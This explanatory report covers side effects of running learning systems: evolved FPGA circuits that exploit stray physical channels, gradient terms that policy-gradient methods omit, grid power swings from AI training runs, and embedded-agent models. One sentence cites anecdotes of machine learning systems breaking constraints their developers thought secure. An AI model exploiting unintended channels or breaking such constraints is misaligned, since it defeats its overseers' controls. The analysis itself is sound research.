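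Experiments of this kind largely stopped when the manufacturer discontinued the chip and newer chips came with undocumented settings. They resumed after programmers reverse-engineered a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved an oscillator on one iCE40 and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output died. Thompson's circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model, but it coped far better with heat and cold, though Thompson tested it over a narrower range of temperatures. The oscillator was also unsteady to begin with, drifting by up to 100 Hz on the chip where it evolved.

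*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes successfully repeating the tone experiment on an iCE40, with over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches. A second research group's success on a different chip suggests that Thompson's result was not a fluke of his hardware, although each evolved circuit may still depend on the chip that produced it.

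Thompson proposed reducing this dependence by testing each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Selection would then favour circuits that worked under all these conditions. But a circuit could still rely on any effect that all the chips shared.

### The evolved radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) describes a circuit that used a signal from outside. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator. An ordinary oscillator gets its timing from a capacitor, but he gave the genetic algorithm only ten transistors and a board of switches that could connect them in any combination.

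The score rewarded a frequency close to the target, a steady frequency, and a strong output. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise, to give selection something to start from. He also anticipated interference from Britain's 50 Hz mains electricity, so he gave the reward for frequency only to outputs above 60 Hz.

In 10 of 20 runs, the algorithm produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. But some other circuits that scored well were not oscillators. An oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs. The waves stayed steady for the two milliseconds in which the equipment sampled the output, which was long enough for the circuits to score well.

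A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. Bird and Layzell traced the aerial to the printed metal tracks on the circuit board, which led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. As evidence that the input drew so little current, they reported that the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near the circuit, and stayed high until the hand moved away or the person touched an earth connection. This is good evidence that the circuit could pick up signals from the air, but weaker evidence that the signals came from the PCs. Bird and Layzell do not report switching the PCs off to check.

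Layzell's other circuits depended on their surroundings in different ways. One worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current reached the 0-volt line through the instrument. A simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a resistor reproduced this behaviour. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the laboratory heavily filtered its power supply. Reloading these circuits made them work again whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

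The dependence on switch order comes especially close to a side effect of execution. Two loading procedures left the switches in the same final positions, but only one produced a working oscillator. Bird and Layzell suggest that the successful procedure left some initial condition, such as an electric charge, that the circuit needed. A description of the finished circuit would not include that charge, just as a policy does not include the heat that its program leaves in a processor.

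### The direction of the effects

In the radio, the surroundings influenced the circuit through an input to the transistors that the experimenters had never declared. In Thompson's chip, one part of the circuit influenced another by an undeclared physical route. These experiments show that a design can omit a channel and that a learning process can come to depend on it. Neither experiment showed a circuit harming its environment, so neither is direct evidence for the outward effects that a side effect of execution usually involves.

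If Bird and Layzell's explanation is right, the PCs gave off radio waves as a by-product of running, and those waves changed what happened elsewhere in the room. Bird and Layzell do not identify which PCs were responsible. If the computer that ran the genetic algorithm was one of them, the learning process was selecting circuits for their response to the radio waves it produced by running.

Trial and error was also safe in Thompson's experiment. He notes that no configuration could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any string without checks. If some strings could have burned out the chip, the experiment would have contained a trap, which is an irreversible change after which the learner can no longer do well. A random search over 1,800 bits might have tried one of those strings long before generation 4,100.

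### When a learner responds to its own execution

Whether a learner exploits effects like these depends on how it estimates the result of changing itself. The derivation below is original to this report, but each step is ordinary calculus.

Let an agent have adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and let π(a) be the probability that it takes action a, which depends on θ. In the standard model, θ can affect the return only by changing the actions. Suppose instead that the return also depends on θ directly, perhaps because some weights make the processor draw more power. The return is then R(a, θ), and its expected value is

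J(θ) = Σ π(a) · R(a, θ),

where the sum runs over the possible actions. Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms. Because ∇π equals π · ∇log π, the gradient, or slope, of the expected return is

∇J = E[R ∇log π(a)] + E[∂R/∂θ].

The first term is the gain from choosing different actions. The second is the gain from running different parameters while choosing the same actions.

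Policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of reinforcement learning algorithms, estimate only the first term. The agent acts, records its returns, and adjusts θ to make the actions that earned high returns more likely. This is correct in the standard model, where the second term is zero. Other methods change θ slightly, run the agent, and measure its return. They estimate both terms, because the measured return reflects all of θ's effects on it. Thompson's genetic algorithm ranks circuits instead of calculating slopes, but it also scores the whole physical result.

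Suppose θ is a single number that does not affect the probabilities of the agent's actions, and the return is R = −θ². Then ∇log π is 0, so the policy gradient is 0, and an agent that starts at θ = 3 stays there and keeps receiving −9. Measuring the return at θ = 2.9 and θ = 3.1 gives −8.41 and −9.61. The return falls by 1.2 over a distance of 0.2, a slope of −6, so a method that uses these measurements lowers θ towards 0.

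The missing term can also make the policy gradient point the wrong way. Suppose the agent chooses between an action worth 10 and an action worth nothing. It takes the valuable one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which rises with θ, and running the agent again lowers the return by θ². At θ = 3, it takes the valuable action about 95% of the time. The first term is about +0.45, so the policy gradient raises θ further. But the second term is −6, so the true slope is about −5.55 and raising θ lowers the return. The best θ is close to 1, where the agent takes the valuable action only 73% of the time but the return is about 6.3, compared with 0.5 at θ = 3.

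In a task with many steps, running the agent may also change the next state, as when a processor drains a battery. The transition function is then P(s′ | s, a, θ). This is related to performative reinforcement learning, in which the environment responds to the policy itself. The usual derivation of the policy gradient drops the transition probabilities because they normally do not depend on θ. When they do, the estimator also omits their contribution to the gradient.

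Policy-gradient methods can still account for some side effects of computing. When a language model reasons for too long by writing tokens, and its training treats each token as an action, the loss from delay enters the gradient through the first term. Training in games that did not pause could teach a small model to manage its own delay in this way. The gradient leaves out effects that come directly from the parameters, such as a difference in power use between two networks that write identical text. People can still account for those effects outside the gradient. For example, an engineer who trains ten robots by policy gradient and keeps the one whose battery lasts longest is selecting on the whole return.

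Even a method that measures the whole return responds only to effects that change its measurements. If a circuit disturbs a neighbour's radio without altering the score, the disturbance contributes nothing to ∂R/∂θ, and no method in this section will reduce it. One circuit can also leave behind conditions that affect the next circuit's score, so Thompson reset the chip before each test.

### Whether the effects are too small to matter

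Electromagnetic coupling and stray charge are far too weak to matter in most computers, because digital design exists largely to make them irrelevant. A working processor gives the same answer on a warm day as on a cold one, and ordinary neural network training calculates gradients from a formula that doesn't include stray charge.

The objection is weaker for a learner that selects on physical results. Selection compares candidates, so an effect only has to be large enough to change their order. In Thompson's algorithm, the number of offspring depended on rank, so a circuit that was slightly ahead got as many offspring as one that was far ahead. The effect must still stand out from the noise in the test, but repeated tests can reveal quite small differences.

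Thompson's measuring equipment gave slightly different readings for the two tones even when a circuit simply passed its input through to its output. The correction he applied implies a difference of about 0.7%. Without the correction, these useless circuits earned a small positive score, which kept the algorithm from finding better ones.

Small effects can also add up. When Thompson fixed certain cells in the top-left corner one at a time, performance dropped so slightly that his automatic tests missed it, even though they were longer than the tests used in evolution. When he fixed all of these cells at once, the drop was quite noticeable. The finished circuit relied on the cells as a group, although selection may never have favoured any one of them individually.

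In a more recent experiment, an evolved circuit used similar physical properties as memory. Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*, evolved networks of 100 logic cells on a modern FPGA. One network had to repeat each bit of an incoming stream three places later, which requires memory. It reached 100% accuracy in under 250 generations with no memory chip or other storage. The bits persisted in the hardware's capacitance and in the time signals took to travel through it.

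Selection in a simulator cannot make a circuit rely on an effect that the simulator lacks. The simulated return depends only on the action, so the second term of the gradient is zero and a method that perturbs θ measures nothing extra. Layzell simulated one of his oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuit, and the simulated circuit did not oscillate. Norman-Tenazas and colleagues thought a simulation of their networks would be very slow and unlikely to match the details of the hardware.

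Bird and Layzell argue that simulating the evolution of a new kind of sensor is practically impossible, because the programmer has to specify in advance which features of the world can affect the device. The oscilloscope case supports their argument. The simulation reproduced the effect after Layzell had identified the oscilloscope's role, but a simulation written before then would probably have left it out.

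An agent trained entirely in a simulator can still exploit errors in the simulator's rules and in the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour by machine learning systems, including cases in which a system broke constraints its developers thought were secure. But a simulated agent cannot learn to use the heat of the computer running the simulation unless that heat changes the simulated results. The trained policy may later run on a physical robot, where its program does affect the battery and the temperature. Its training will not have favoured programs that affect them less.

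## Power swings caused by large training runs

A computer running a simulated task draws power and gives off heat, even though the task can leave the computer out. For most programs, this matters only for the electricity bill. But the largest AI training runs draw tens of megawatts or more, and their demand rises and falls with the steps of the algorithm. Power grid engineers worry about these swings.

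### Why erasing information releases heat

Some of a computer's heat follows from the laws of physics. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a program resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states of the cell have become one. The basic laws of physics never merge two distinct states of a whole system, so the difference between the starting states must persist somewhere else, and it ends up in the random motion of the atoms around the cell. The entropy of the surroundings, which measures how many microscopic arrangements they could be in, rises by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature T, erasing one bit therefore releases heat of at least

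E = kT ln 2.

Rolf Landauer proposed this bound in 1961. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules a bit.

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) common in AI training, draws about 700 watts at full load and performs at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erased 32 bits, an assumption made only to illustrate the scale, Landauer's minimum would be about 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The chip uses more than 7 million times as much, mostly to switch transistors and move data.

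Reversible computing is in principle the exception to Landauer's bound. An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so nobody can recover the input from an output of 0. A reversible computer keeps enough extra bits to reconstruct every earlier state. It erases nothing as it calculates, so Landauer's argument sets no minimum for its heat. The bound depends on the program rather than the policy, because two programs that compute the same policy can erase different numbers of bits.

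### How a training algorithm shapes demand

In a large training run, thousands of GPUs work on one model. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describe the usual cycle. Each GPU runs the model on its own share of a small batch of data and calculates the gradient of the model's error on that share. The GPUs then combine their gradients over the network, and every copy of the model makes the same update:

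θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N

Here θₖ denotes the parameters after k updates, gᵢ is the gradient from GPU i, and η sets the step size. The sum needs all N gradients, so no GPU can start the next step until the slowest has finished.

A GPU draws close to its rated maximum power while it calculates. While it exchanges gradients, its arithmetic units do little work, and Choukse and colleagues report that its power can fall almost to the idle level. All the GPUs go through these phases together, so the whole site's demand rises and falls with them. If 50,000 GPUs went through the same cycle independently, most of their fluctuations would cancel. For N GPUs, the total fluctuation is proportional to √N if they run independently and to N if they are synchronized, so synchronization makes it about 224 times larger here.

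Sources differ on how far power drops during the exchange. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) reports that power draw during pauses in a training cycle is often 60–70% of the peak, because the hardware doesn't fully lower its clock speed between batches. If 50,000 GPUs each draw 700 watts while calculating, they use 35 megawatts in total. A fall to 10% of that would be a swing of 31.5 megawatts, and a fall to 65% would be a swing of about 12 megawatts.

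The algorithm and its hardware also determine how often power demand swings. If the GPUs calculate for 1.5 seconds and exchange gradients for 0.5 seconds, demand cycles every 2 seconds, or at 0.5 hertz. A faster network that cut the exchange to 0.1 seconds would raise the frequency to about 0.63 hertz without changing the model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) lists model size, batch size, the division of work among GPUs, the network and the hardware as factors that can change the frequency from one run to the next.

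### Frequencies that concern grid operators

A power grid has natural frequencies, as a bridge does, and repeated pushes at one of them can build up a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues recorded the power drawn by racks of H100s during a large training job and found the variation concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz. They describe three ranges in which grids resonate:

- Below about 1 hertz, regions joined by long transmission lines can oscillate against each other.
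- From about 1 to 2.5 hertz, generators in the same plant or in neighbouring plants can do so.
- From about 7 to over 100 hertz, the shafts that connect turbines to generators can twist back and forth, which may fatigue or break them.

The recorded swings overlap the two lower ranges. Choukse and colleagues also describe the swings as close to the resonances of turbine shafts, but by their own figures those resonances begin at 7 hertz. Demand that jumps between two levels has weaker components at multiples of its basic frequency, so a probably small part of the variation could reach the shafts' resonances.

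As a precedent, they cite a generator in Florida that became unstable in January 2019 and drove an oscillation of about 200 megawatts until operators took it out of service. The oscillation caused no serious disruption, but they warn that large training jobs could drive much stronger ones. Their range of "tens or hundreds of megawatts" is a general estimate for large clusters, not a measurement from their own recording. They also claim that several utilities have documented the effects of synchronized computing, but for this they cite the same 2019 document as for the Florida generator.

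### What grid organisations reported in 2025 and 2026

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. Its *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) finds that large loads can force oscillations between 0.1 and 30 hertz, either through unintended interactions between control systems or through their normal work, such as AI training. It also finds that grid operators have no guideline or limit for judging when such an oscillation threatens reliability. E&E News reports in *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* that a NERC white paper rates the power swings of AI training as high in both likelihood and impact.

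NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert dated 4 May, lists seven actions for grid companies. For example, they should find out how fast a data centre's demand can change and whether it will train AI models. They should also review a site's effects on the grid again if it converts from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but the actions are not mandatory and carry no penalties. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says NERC issued the alert after observing sudden drops in demand and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds".

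The evidence that training steps have already disturbed a grid is weaker than the evidence that they could. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) mentions oscillations at a cryptocurrency mine in Texas and at a data centre supplied by the utility Dominion, but attributes them to complex interactions between control systems. NERC (2026) also refers to events in Virginia and Texas in which large data centres responded to grid instability and amplified it. Neither account identifies an algorithm's cycle of calculating and waiting as the cause. Ko and Zhu (2025) simulated that cycle on two test grids and concluded that its power swings can amplify a grid's natural oscillations.

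### Ways to flatten the load

Choukse and colleagues tested remedies in software, chips and energy storage. Their software remedy, Firefly, monitors each GPU and starts extra matrix multiplications when activity falls. It can keep power at the GPU's rated maximum throughout the cycle, and slowed training by less than 5%. But Firefly needs processor cores and data bandwidth to check the GPUs every millisecond, and a fault in the extra work can crash the training run. The extra multiplications usually have no other purpose, so the energy they use is wasted.

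NVIDIA's GB200 chips have a similar function. An operator can limit how fast a chip's power rises and falls, and can set a minimum power that the chip draws even when it is nearly idle. In a simulation based on the recorded training job, setting the minimum to 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. The minimum can't be set any higher, and brief peaks can still reach at least 110% of the rating, so power can still swing by at least 20% of the rating. A 100-megawatt job therefore could not use this function to meet a utility's 10-megawatt limit on swings.

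Batteries or capacitors in the server racks could smooth demand without deliberately wasting energy. They would charge while the GPUs exchange gradients and discharge while they calculate. Suppose demand is 35 megawatts for 1.5 seconds and 3.5 megawatts for 0.5 seconds, for an average of about 27 megawatts. To hold the site at that average, the storage must absorb 23.6 megawatts for half a second, which is 11.8 megajoules or about 3.3 kilowatt-hours. Slower swings need more storage. If each phase lasted ten times as long, the site would need ten times the capacity, and starting or stopping a whole run requires more still. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack storage with one of the GPU methods, so that the GPU method handles starts, stops and moments when the storage runs out. They also recommend a fast monitoring system that would throttle or disconnect equipment if a dangerous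 frequency appeared anyway.

Larger, site-level batteries can also help. According to NERC's assessment of gaps, utility-scale batteries with suitable electronics can reduce slow current oscillations by roughly 70%.

Another option is to change the algorithm so that the GPUs no longer wait for one another. Choukse and colleagues ask researchers to explore this but note that asynchronous training can reduce accuracy or make learning less reliable. The other remedies don't change the sequence of updates, so they should produce the same model.

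### The slower cycle in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds a slower cycle because the model has to generate experience before it can learn from it. A language model writes several responses to each problem, each response receives a reward, and the GPUs then use the rewarded responses to update the model's parameters. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, measured GPU power during this process. The model generates each response one token at a time, so memory speed can limit generation more than arithmetic speed does. During updates, the GPUs process whole responses in batches and typically do more calculations in parallel.

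The length of the slower cycle depends partly on what the model writes, because a batch isn't complete until its longest response is finished. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that a few very long chains of reasoning, some close to a limit of 32,000 tokens, could hold up training, and that adding more GPUs for generation did not fully solve the problem. If the model learns to write longer responses, the cycle slows down, so this part of the power pattern results from the policy's own actions.

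Power swings also depend on scheduling. If the same GPUs alternate between generating responses and updating the model, the site's demand changes with each phase. If separate groups of GPUs do the two jobs in turn, one group's demand rises as the other's falls, and the total stays fairly level if the groups draw similar amounts. If both groups work at once, the slower cycle of generating and updating should largely disappear from the total. However, timing then affects which responses go into each update, so changing the schedule may also change the trained model.

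Measurements of reinforcement learning's power use cover only small runs. Sharma and colleagues published the average power of each phase on 32 GPUs, and none of their runs used more than 80. They measured only the GPUs, not cooling, network equipment or other processors. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset that records GPU power over time, uses fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, to represent training. There appears to be no public power trace from a reinforcement learning run on tens of thousands of GPUs, so the size of the slow swings such a run would cause at the grid connection is uncertain.

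### Identical models, different loads

A training algorithm turns data and initial parameters into a finished model, and many programs can carry it out. Training can therefore have side effects of execution too, with the finished model in place of the policy. Suppose a site trains two models, each on 25,000 GPUs that alternate between one second of calculating and one second of exchanging gradients. Each run draws 17.5 megawatts while calculating and 1.75 while exchanging. Program p starts both runs together, so the site's demand alternates between 35 and 3.5 megawatts. Program q starts the second run one second later, so demand stays at 19.25 megawatts while both are running. Both programs produce the same two models and use the same amount of electricity. In practice, the length of a step varies, so a controller would have to keep the runs offset.

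Total electricity use can also differ between programs that should produce the same model. In one comparison, Sharma and colleagues lowered the GPUs' clock speed from a peak of 1,980 megahertz to 1,500 for generating responses and 1,200 for updating the model. This cut the GPU energy used per token that contributed to training by 28.2% and slowed training by 0.4%. Generating and updating took turns in these runs, so slower clocks did not change which responses went into an update. They therefore expect the model's accuracy to stay the same, though they report no accuracy figures for these runs.

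Using less electricity can make demand less steady. Sharma and colleagues also built a program that adjusts clock speeds during training and, in some arrangements, slows waiting GPUs to 345 megahertz. This saves energy but can deepen the drop in demand between phases. The GB200's minimum-power setting instead uses extra energy to raise demand during pauses.

The training objective registers none of this. Its value L(θ) is calculated from the parameters and the data, and programs p and q produce the same parameters in the same order. Every loss and every gradient is therefore the same under both. Adding a penalty for power swings would not help. Let S(p) be the size of the swings under program p, and let λ be the weight of the penalty. Since S depends on the schedule and not on θ, the gradient with respect to θ is

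∇[L(θ) + λS(p)] = ∇L(θ),

and training proceeds exactly as before. In reinforcement learning, S may depend partly on θ through the length of the responses, so a penalty could teach the model to write shorter ones. It still could not teach the model to start the second run a second later. Only whoever chooses the program can do that.

### When engineering outside the objective is enough

Engineers can reply that they don't rely on a loss function to protect turbines. Other industries also connect machines with uneven power demand, such as electric arc furnaces, to the grid, and engineers manage them with connection rules, protective equipment and storage. NERC's guideline takes the same approach to AI, recommending that training sites use software, GPU power smoothing and rack storage as grid companies direct.

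This reply is convincing when people know about the effect, can measure it, and can limit it before it does damage. Power swings largely meet these conditions. The best remedies also require no knowledge of the training program. Storage with enough capacity smooths the site's demand whether the GPUs run p or q, so the developers can rewrite their code without asking the utility.

A study of one run's effect on the grid gives less protection, because a new batch size or a faster network can move the swings to a different frequency. NERC's alert covers changes in a site's use, but a developer may change the batch size many times without changing that use. Engineers also need a design limit, but NERC found no general limit for forced oscillations.

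Controlling a side effect through engineering outside the objective works less well if the effect is unknown or does lasting damage before anyone measures it. Choukse and colleagues could recommend storage and monitoring because they knew which quantity to measure and roughly which frequencies to avoid. Layzell knew neither before his circuits began to pick up radio waves.

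## Agents computed by their own environment

The standard model includes a side effect of execution only if someone adds it, as an engineer might add the battery charge that computing uses. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, proposed a model that includes such effects from the start, because the environment runs the agent's code. The agent is a string of bits inside the environment, and the environment's laws determine how those bits change.

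### Moving the code into the world

Orseau and Ring built the model in two stages. In the first, which they call space embedding, the agent's code and memory lie in the environment, which can read and change them. At each step the agent proposes a new version of its own code, and the environment produces the version the agent actually gets. But a separate device still runs the code. This device has unlimited computing power, returns each result immediately, and works independently of whatever computes the environment.

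Space embedding already rules out a learner that does well everywhere, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Since the environment has access to the code, it could also reward program p and punish program q when both compute the same policy. But it would be responding to the text of q, and running q would still take no time and produce no heat.

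The second stage, space-time embedding, removes the separate device. The environment computes the agent with the same resources it uses for everything else. Orseau and Ring suggest picturing a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine treats that tape like any other part of its working memory.

They also describe an agent in a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. The agent starts as a square patch of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart", and earns a reward of 1 for every step the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best patch keeps its heart alive longest on average, perhaps by detecting gliders and avoiding them. But any machinery that detects gliders would also be made of cells, which would affect their neighbours as they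 worked, so a badly designed patch could destroy its own heart by computing.

### The value of an initial program

The value of a history is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

where the sum runs over every possible πₜ. The terms have the following meanings:

- πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, both code and memory. The designers write π₁, and the world produces the rest.
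- ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) is the probability that the world produces πₜ after the earlier contents.
- u is the utility of the history so far, a number between 0 and 1.
- γₜ is the weight of step t. The weights add up to 1, so the total value stays finite.
- The last V is the value of everything after step t, which the same formula gives.

The best agent is then the initial program with the highest value:

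π* = arg max V(π₁), over programs π₁ of at most l bits.

The equation has no separate terms for actions or observations because the environment can write observations directly into the agent's memory and read actions from it. The equation also has only one maximization. AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, maximizes over its action in every future cycle, whereas here the designers choose π₁ and ρ predicts all the agent's later decisions. Orseau and Ring conclude that whatever process writes the initial program makes the only genuine choice, though they add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

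The limit l is necessary because the best program might otherwise be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret it as the most bits the programmers are prepared to write. It applies only to π₁, so the program can grow later if the world allows it. The model needs no time limit, since the world determines how much computing happens in each step.

### How execution enters the value

For the battery robot from earlier, suppose u is the reward at each step and each of the first 100 steps has a weight of 1/100. Under p the robot earns 1 a step for 50 steps, so V(p) is 0.5. Under q it earns the same for only 20 steps, so V(q) is 0.2. The cruder program earned 0.8 a step for all 100 steps, so its value is 0.8, the highest of the three. Nobody has to add a penalty for computing or decide whether delay belongs to the policy, because the probabilities in ρ depend on the program's bits, and p and q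 have different bits even though they compute the same policy.

Heat, delay and hardware faults all enter this way. If the processor gets so hot that a bit in memory flips, the next πₜ contains the flipped bit, and ρ gives the probability of that happening. Orseau and Ring make the general point that an embedded agent necessarily affects its environment whenever it computes. They add that it could even improve the physical device it runs on, an effect that AIXI can neither predict nor control.

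Whether an effect counts depends on how much of the world πₜ covers. If it covers only the agent's memory, then interference that ruins a neighbour's radio affects the value only if it later changes that memory. Orseau and Ring allow πₜ to cover the whole environment after the first step, while limiting π₁ to at most l bits. The utility function could then count the damage to the radio, but only if the designers included such damage in it.

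The model also avoids a problem of self-reference. An agent that wants to predict all the effects of its computing must also predict the effects of the computation that makes the prediction. Orseau and Ring instead value each program from outside and select the best one, which will reason about itself only as far as that helps. Anyone who wants to write a program that reasons about its own successors still faces this problem. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on self-modifying agents in this setting. In one model based on formal logic, they show that a naive approach lets an agent put off an important task forever.

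### What the definition leaves open

To use the equation, the designers need ρ, which amounts to a complete theory of how the universe would respond to every program they might install. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". They suggest treating it as a mixture of all computable environments, weighted by what people already know. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, praises the framework for assuming so little, but objects that it gives no way to calculate ρ because it makes no assumption about what the agent observes. He concludes that it cannot be the basis of a solution. The suggested mixture answers part of this objection in principle, but nobody can compute it either.

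Even if ρ were known, the search would be enormous, because there are about 10⁵⁴² possible programs of 1,800 bits, the length Thompson used for his evolved circuits. His experiment was a rough physical version of the same selection that needed no model of ρ, but it tested only about 250,000 candidates, none of which could damage the chip.

If a program could destroy the machine, this kind of testing would not be safe. Suppose the designers have two programs, p and q, and believe that exactly one of them will burn out the processor as soon as it runs. They assign a probability of 0.1 to it being p and 0.9 to it being q. If the safe program earns a total utility of 1, then V(p) is 0.9 and V(q) is 0.1. They should install p, which still has a 0.1 chance of destroying the machine before it learns anything. The equation ranks the programs correctly given the designers' beliefs, but it does not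 provide a safe way to improve those beliefs. If p survives, what it learns afterwards depends on how they wrote it, and the equation does not provide a learning method.

Hibbard proposes instead that an agent should learn a model of itself from its own history. The agent calculates how valuable its past choices turned out to be, treats those values as further observations, and learns to predict them. A model like this could capture the effect of the agent's computing if that effect had lowered past values, but it would have no data about a program the agent had never run.

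Because of the same objections, other researchers have worked on narrower models. Wyeth and Hutter say that space-time embedding seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but assumes so little that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on agents like AIXI, accepts that real agents are part of their environment but covers only agents separate from it, because decision making for embedded agents was "still underdeveloped".

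### Environments that can change the agent

A less drastic approach keeps actions and observations, so that ordinary learning algorithms still run, and lets the environment respond to something besides the actions. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, gives the environment access to the agents themselves. His transition function has the form

T(state, agents, actions) = (new state, new agents).

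Each agent has a set of sensors, a set of actions and a "brain", which consists of its learning algorithm and memory. At every tick of a shared clock, the brain receives a reward and sensor readings, and it returns an action and an updated brain. The environment can then add, remove or alter agents.

Miles tested this model on a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches a goal. One cell contains whisky. If the agent steps on it, the probability that the agent acts at random rises to 0.9 and stays there. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each situation, cannot learn to avoid the whisky. It calculates the value of each action as if the agent will make the best choices afterwards, so the value of stepping on the whisky does not reflect the reward lost through the random moves that follow.

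Miles's own algorithm, called just-copy-it, makes a copy of the agent before accepting any change. The copy drinks the whisky while the original stands still and compares the copy's rewards with its own earlier rewards. This worked in most runs, but in one run the copy happened to do better after drinking, so the original drank too. When Miles added coffee, which reversed the effect of the whisky, Q-learning learned to drink the coffee and avoid the whisky. When he added soap, which erased the table of values, Q-learning failed again because it could not remember what the soap had done. The copying algorithm learned to avoid the soap because only the copy's memory was erased.

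The harm from the whisky is a side effect of an action, because it depends on where the agent walks. Miles's model can represent damage to an agent's hardware as a change to its brain or sensors. But the model treats a brain as a function, so p and q are the same brain if they always return the same actions and updates. The environment therefore cannot damage one because it runs hot without also damaging the other. Every brain also responds within one tick, however hard the calculation, and Miles assumes that sensors work instantly and without side effects. He suggests that future work add limits on computing resources.

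Copying would also protect less well against the effects of running an algorithm. Miles notes that the method would fail if the soap could also erase the memories of other agents. It would fail in the same way if the copy and the original ran on the same processor, because a program that overheats the processor harms both.

### Environments that respond to a policy

An environment might also respond to what an agent would do in situations that have not occurred. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, define an extended environment as a function μ that takes the agent as an input along with the history:

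next observation and reward = μ(π, history).

The environment can simulate π on any history. In one example, the agent sees a button on a quarter of its turns, and gets 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns, the environment simulates the agent to check whether it would have pushed a button if one were there. The agent gets −1 if it would have and 1 if it would not. An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 a turn, and one that never pushes averages +0.5. Four standard algorithms, each trained for 100,000 steps, averaged between −0.24 and −0.50. They did poorly because pushing a visible button always earns the higher immediate reward, and nothing they observe links pushing to the losses on other turns.

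Alexander and colleagues also prove that two agents can earn different rewards even if they act identically in every history that can arise. This can happen when the environment bases rewards on what each agent would do after taking an action that it never takes. In the standard model, two such agents always have the same value.

An extended environment still cannot distinguish p from q, which compute the same agent. Alexander and colleagues call an environment computable only if it gives the same response to every program that computes a given agent. A simulator running p could count its steps, but the definition forbids the environment from using that count. Without this condition, the environment could punish slow programs, though the time would still pass inside the simulation. The model also leaves out the heat and faults that come from running the agent.

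Bell and colleagues study a similar dependence in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). One of their examples is a self-driving car that always drives cautiously. Other drivers who know this may cut in front of it more often, which makes its journeys longer and removes some of the benefit of caution. The term "Newcomblike" comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you also to take an open box containing $1,000.

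Learning is difficult here because the policy affects the rewards both through the actions it chooses and through the prediction. Suppose the predictor always knows the policy. A policy of taking only the closed box earns $1,000,000, and a policy of taking both earns $1,000. But whatever is in the closed box, taking both pays $1,000 more than taking it alone. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a result by Bell and colleagues that algorithms which learn the values of actions can converge only to "ratifiable" policies. A policy is ratifiable if each action it takes is the best one available, given how the environment responds to that policy. In this version of the problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so any such algorithm that converges ends up with $1,000.

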